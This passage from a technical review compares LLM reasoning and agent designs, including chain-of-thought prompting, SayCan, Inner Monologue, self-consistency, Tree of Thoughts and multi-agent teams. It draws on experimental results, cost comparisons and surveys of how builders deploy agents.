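Wei and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested chain-of-thought prompting on 120 of SayCan's requests. They listed objects and locations in the prompt, and the model wrote the entire plan as text, without a robot or an affordance function. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

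| Model | Direct prompting | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Codex | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| UL2 20B | 20.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-3 350M | 12.5 | 0.8 |

PaLM gained about 13 correct plans, while Codex gained only three. The scores of UL2 and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 doubled, which is further evidence that models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters can benefit. PaLM scored 83.3% when it wrote the explanation after the plan, so most of its gain depended on the explanation coming first.

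Two of PaLM's mistakes show what an affordance function can and can't fix. When asked for a drink other than Coke, the model planned to fetch a Sprite, which wasn't among the listed objects. A reliable affordance function would have given picking up the missing Sprite a low score. When asked for something salty, the model chose lime soda. The robot could have fetched the soda easily, so an affordance function would not have prevented that mistake.

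### What would it mean to choose between them?

PaLM scored 91.7% with a chain of thought, and SayCan planned 84% of its requests correctly. These results don't show that chain-of-thought prompting beats SayCan, because the two tests used different sets of requests and the chain-of-thought test didn't involve the robot's actual surroundings.

SayCan needs a robot with a set of skills to choose from. Anyone building a planner for such a robot has two separate decisions to make. The first is whether the model should explain the request before planning, which adds only a sentence or two of text. The second is how to limit the plan to things the robot can do. SayCan uses an affordance function for this, while a simpler system can list the available objects and skills in the prompt and rely on the model to use only those.

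Ahn and colleagues came closest to testing the second decision when they had the model write a plan and matched each step to the most similar skill. Of these plans, 74% were correct, compared with 84% of SayCan's. The simpler version avoids the work on affordance functions, but it still needs the trained skills and the 11 months of demonstrations behind them.

### Later robot planners

SayCan's plan can become wrong when a skill fails. If the robot drops the sponge, the plan still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the prompt contains nothing to correct it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) extended the prompt with reports of whether each skill had worked and which objects were visible. As in ReAct, the model could then read the results of its actions before choosing the next one.

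Inner Monologue compared SayCan with versions that gave the language model feedback, in 120 kitchen trials. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan without feedback succeeded in 30.8% of the trials. Reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding a list of visible objects raised it to 60.4%. The improvement was largest when people interfered, because SayCan had no explicit way to notice a failure and try again. However, people supplied the lists of objects, so the 60.4% figure assumes better vision than the robot had. The language model also sometimes ignored the reports and proposed using objects that weren't there.

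Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots don't have to choose from a list of skills, but they still need people to demonstrate tasks. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* says a person typically steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

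General-purpose language models can also control robots, but their performance depends heavily on what they are connected to. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic and other companies on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models moved the robot's arm directly, they completed 0% to 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. The vision-language-action model did better unsupervised on familiar tasks, but it couldn't do three new tasks on which the strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

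More reasoning made little difference to most of the models, but better information about the scene could help much more. One tool let the model select part of the camera image and get the name and distance of the object there. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

Speed is another reason to leave the movements to a separate model. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands per second. Even without reasoning, the language models produced fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models responded. Writing a chain of thought before each movement would slow the models further.

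Google DeepMind also divides the work between two models. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, one model tracked the overall job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled a humanoid robot's arms and hands. The robot sorted metal brackets from bins into containers with a 96% success rate, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

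## Why do builders often choose the simpler method?

Builders often choose a simpler method because it is easier to control and fix. Experiments mostly support this choice, since elaborate methods tend to lose their advantage when a simple method can use as much compute. Adding extra steps or tools helps more when they give the model outside information or a reliable check on its work.

### What do builders use?

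Evidence about systems in real use is scarce. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November of that year. Of those surveyed, 86 described an agent that people were already using, at least in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One system, which prepares insurance requests for doctors, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but not which one comes next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

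These systems were simple in that people kept control of them, but they could still have many parts. Some worked through more than 20 subtasks, and one team wrote its own ReAct loop to avoid depending on outside software. The figures don't show how many builders use a single chain of thought, vote over several chains or search a tree. The study covered only agents, so it also left out anyone who needed only a prompt.

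The samples are small and far from random. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and recruited survey respondents partly through events and a course at Berkeley, where many of the researchers work. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points even in a random sample. Agents have also become more capable since 2025, and builders may now let them take more steps.

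In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. The company had worked with dozens of teams and reports that the most successful ones used simple patterns. It says that for many applications, a single model call with retrieved documents and examples is usually enough. Anthropic gives no figures to support this, but it charges by the token and would earn more from complicated systems, which makes its advice somewhat more credible.

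### What does each method require?

The table compares the five methods as their inventors first used them.

| Method | Model calls per question | Parts to build | Outside information | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One | A prompt | None | An early mistake spoils later steps |
| Self-consistency | Often 5 to 40 | A prompt and a program to count answers | None | Most chains make the same mistake |
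| Tree of Thoughts | Dozens to hundreds | Prompts to propose and rate steps, and a search program | None | The model proposes no good step or rejects one |
| ReAct | One per step, from a few to dozens | Tools and a program to run them | Search results or other observations | The model repeats itself or searches without success |
| SayCan | A score for every skill at every step | A robot with trained skills, and affordance functions | The robot's present situation | The plan stops too early, or the robot fails to carry it out |

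ReAct and SayCan use outside information that sampling more chains of thought can't supply. Comparisons at equal compute are therefore most useful for choosing among methods that work from the same information, such as chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts.

### Simple methods with the same budget

An elaborate method may score higher than a single chain of thought only because it makes more model calls. A compute-matched comparison tests this by giving every method about the same amount of compute.

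In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared self-consistency with several other methods, including multi-agent debate and Reflexion, allowing up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. In a debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. Six debaters made 18 calls over three rounds. In Reflexion, a model criticises a failed attempt before making another. Ten attempts and nine critiques took 19 calls.

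Self-consistency generally beat both methods on four of the five question sets and roughly matched them on the fifth, HotpotQA. Each set had only 100 questions, so small differences on any one could be due to chance.

The debaters' answers became more alike with each round, which may explain why further rounds added little. Methods that rely on self-criticism have another problem, because models are poor at recognising their own mistakes and so can't reliably tell when to revise. When GPT-4 judged its answers to GSM8K problems, it approved 99% of the right ones but rejected only 16% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it rejected only 3% of the wrong ones.

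Tree of Thoughts clearly beat self-consistency at the same budget in one case, GPT-4 on Game of 24, because voting soon stopped improving self-consistency's score. With GPT-3.5, self-consistency did considerably better.

Programming allows an even simpler baseline, because code can be tested automatically. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tried such a baseline on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Whenever the code failed the example tests, the baseline called the model again, up to five times, raising the temperature a little each time. It was about as accurate as the best of three elaborate agents. Two of them, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more. The third, LATS, which searches among alternative programs, cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection might still help on harder programming tasks.

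Their result also bears on an attempt to measure the benefits of different methods in a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the method as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

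C′ / C

Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of more than 9 on many tests and made the model about ten times as expensive to run. LATS had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval and cost about 80 times as much to run. Tree of Thoughts cost about 100 times as much to run, but there was too little data to estimate its gain.

These figures can't rank the methods because they are minimum estimates from different experiments. The LATS figure also compares LATS with a basic few-shot prompt. Repeated attempts did about as well as LATS on HumanEval, so much of the gain credited to LATS may come from testing the code and trying again, which doesn't require a tree.

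Fixed procedures also did well on larger programming tasks. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that repairs software without letting the model choose its next action. The model narrows the fault down to particular files, then to functions, then to the places that need editing. It writes several possible repairs and some tests, and the system uses the test results to choose a repair. The system fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, at $0.70 each, and no open-source agent had done better at the time.

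This system makes many model calls, so its success is better evidence for fixed control than for a single prompt. The comparison may also have changed since 2024, because developers now train models to work as programming agents.

### Do newer models work better in teams?

Much of the recent research has tested multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model, or several different models, divide the work or discuss it. Here too, whether the method seems to help depends heavily on the baseline. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports results from an earlier study that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote over the answers the five agents gave before reading one another's was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion itself made the result worse on average.

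Debates are also more expensive than the number of agents suggests. Suppose K agents answer in each of T rounds and read the others' latest answers before each new round. The tokens they use would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reading in the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers. A vote over five answers is therefore a very cheap competitor.

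Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the baseline could sample several answers. It remained in the other 70, although a baseline with several samples could still have a smaller budget than the multi-agent system.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one model to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C the full text available to a single model and M the messages that agents write from that text. Then

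I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. This favours the single model only if it makes perfect use of the full text, and real models often don't.

They tested four models on two sets of questions that each require several facts, giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. In the "sequential" design, each agent solves one part and passes on its result. In the last column, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one.

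| Thinking tokens allowed | One chain | Debate | Sequential | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Debate's lead at 100 tokens is doubtful. Much of it comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 36.8% with one chain and 64.9% with debate on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting did not reliably control how much it thought, so the systems may not have used equal amounts of thinking. With 10,000 tokens, a single chain, debate and the judge score almost the same on average, although debate still did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions. When scores are this close, a builder has little reason to choose the design with more parts.

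*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared self-consistency with six systems that design their own teams of agents. The tests covered science, mathematics, software repair and web research, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Self-consistency with only five chains usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very difficult mathematics questions, on which teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better.

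A team of agents might still help a model that often fails by itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and design with matched compute in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They concluded that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks.

Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using about 7,950 customer service conversations in which another model played the customer. One agent planned and talked to the customer, a second used the company's database, and a third advised on its policies. On average, this team succeeded 28 percentage points less often than a single agent. It also did worse in both cases where the rule predicted it would do better.

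The researchers gave both systems the same limit on tokens written but did not limit tokens read. This should have favoured the team, because its members had to read much of the same material separately. In a pilot, even the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. But the team also had a design fault, because its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools. When the planner ordered changes to data, the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore good evidence against that team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

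### Are cost and delay good reasons to keep things simple?

Cost matters less to some builders than to others. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that running an agent cost little compared with paying the doctors or engineers whose work it did. Cost mattered more to teams that handle large volumes of requests, one of which had fine-tuned an open model to run on computers the company already owned.

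A better financial argument for simplicity is that the same money may buy more elsewhere. Many current models have a setting that controls how much they reason, and a builder can change it without adding any parts. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, more reasoning didn't improve every model's score, but Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.274 out of 1 at its "high" setting to 0.447 at its maximum, the highest score of the 23 agents tested. The maximum setting cost about ten times as much. The "high" setting gives much better value per dollar, but it would be a poor choice for a builder who needs the best possible design.

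Delay is a weak reason for most of the builders in the 2025 study to choose the simpler method. Of the 53 people who answered a question about waiting times, 66% said their systems could take minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed could let the agent work in the background. The other five needed immediate responses, for example in telephone conversations, where a few extra model calls in sequence could make a system unusable.

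### Are simpler systems easier to fix?

Reliability is the reason that builders' accounts support most strongly. In the survey, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Several teams limited what their agents could do because they had no quick way to check the results.

According to Xia and colleagues, an agent can take 30 or 40 turns to repair a fault, which makes it hard to find the turn where it went wrong. With a fixed procedure, a builder can examine each stage separately. Anthropic says that ready-made software for building agents can hide the prompts and responses a builder needs to see. In the customer service experiment, adding agents also created a new place for information to go missing.

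However, a single call can be hard to inspect, because a reasoning model's chain can be long and incomplete. Separate calls at least produce a result after each stage. Some extra parts are also there to catch mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how much teams of agents amplified errors, and found a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 when they had a coordinator. For a builder who wants reliability, a short procedure with checks between stages may be better than an agent that chooses its own steps or one long chain.

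### What happens to the prompts when the model changes?

Each extra part may need its own prompt, as in Tree of Thoughts. ReAct's original prompts needed demonstrations that closely matched the task, which Verma and colleagues call an undue burden on prompt writers. In the 2025 survey, 79% of practitioners wrote their prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% used software to optimise them.

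Such software can reduce the burden. Kapoor and colleagues used it to choose demonstrations for finding the documents needed to answer HotpotQA questions, aiming for both short prompts and accurate results. Compared with the standard optimised prompts, this cut running costs by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama 3 70B, with similar accuracy. Since current models rarely need demonstrations to reason, agent builders may now spend more of their time on tools. Anthropic says it spent longer improving the tools for one of its coding agents than improving the overall prompt. The model kept getting file paths wrong after moving to another folder, until Anthropic made the tool require the full path every time.

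A new model can also make a more complex method unnecessary. On Game of 24, o1-mini with a plain prompt beat GPT-4o with tree search. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 with a simple vote reliably beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens. Builders who spent months improving such a team might have gotten better results by waiting for the next model.

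But simple systems can break too. Some teams in the 2025 study kept older models running because their prompts and tests no longer worked properly with newer ones. ReAct's loop of thinking and acting has outlasted several generations of models because developers made it part of training. New models seem most likely to replace methods that guide their reasoning, and least likely to replace tools that provide information or carry out actions.

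### When is the extra machinery worth building?

A task that depends on current information or on changes in the outside world needs tools, however well the model reasons. Nine of the 20 teams in the 2025 study had systems that retrieved information while running. Of the surveyed practitioners who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent. That figure is probably biased toward agents, because these practitioners had already deployed one.

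Teams of agents can help when a task divides into fairly independent parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a coordinated team scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on a financial analysis test. On web research, the best gain was 9.2%. On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Builders can often tell in advance whether a task has fairly independent parts or steps that depend on earlier ones.

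The way the work is divided also matters. Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 problems about investors' trades, in which a model had to find prices in long tables and work out who reached a target first. In their own team of agents, one model identified the parts of the problem, others found the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and an ordinary program compared the results. This team did better than automatically designed teams and, except with GPT-4o, offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than self-consistency. Because the researchers designed both the problems and the team, the result shows what a well-matched design can do rather than what a typical builder should expect.

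More agents can also help when the text is badly corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, a single chain did better than the sequential team, but when they replaced 70%, the team did better. The single chain still did better when they added irrelevant sentences to intact text.

Adding agents to a team can cause problems, such as higher token use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents worked together to build web applications, and the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, even though the number used per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

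Extensive search is easiest to justify when something other than the model can check the results, such as tests for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a system for solving competitive programming problems. It solved almost no problems with a single attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, where a problem counted as solved if any of AlphaCode's ten best answers was right. Most of those attempts would have been wasted without a way to choose among them.
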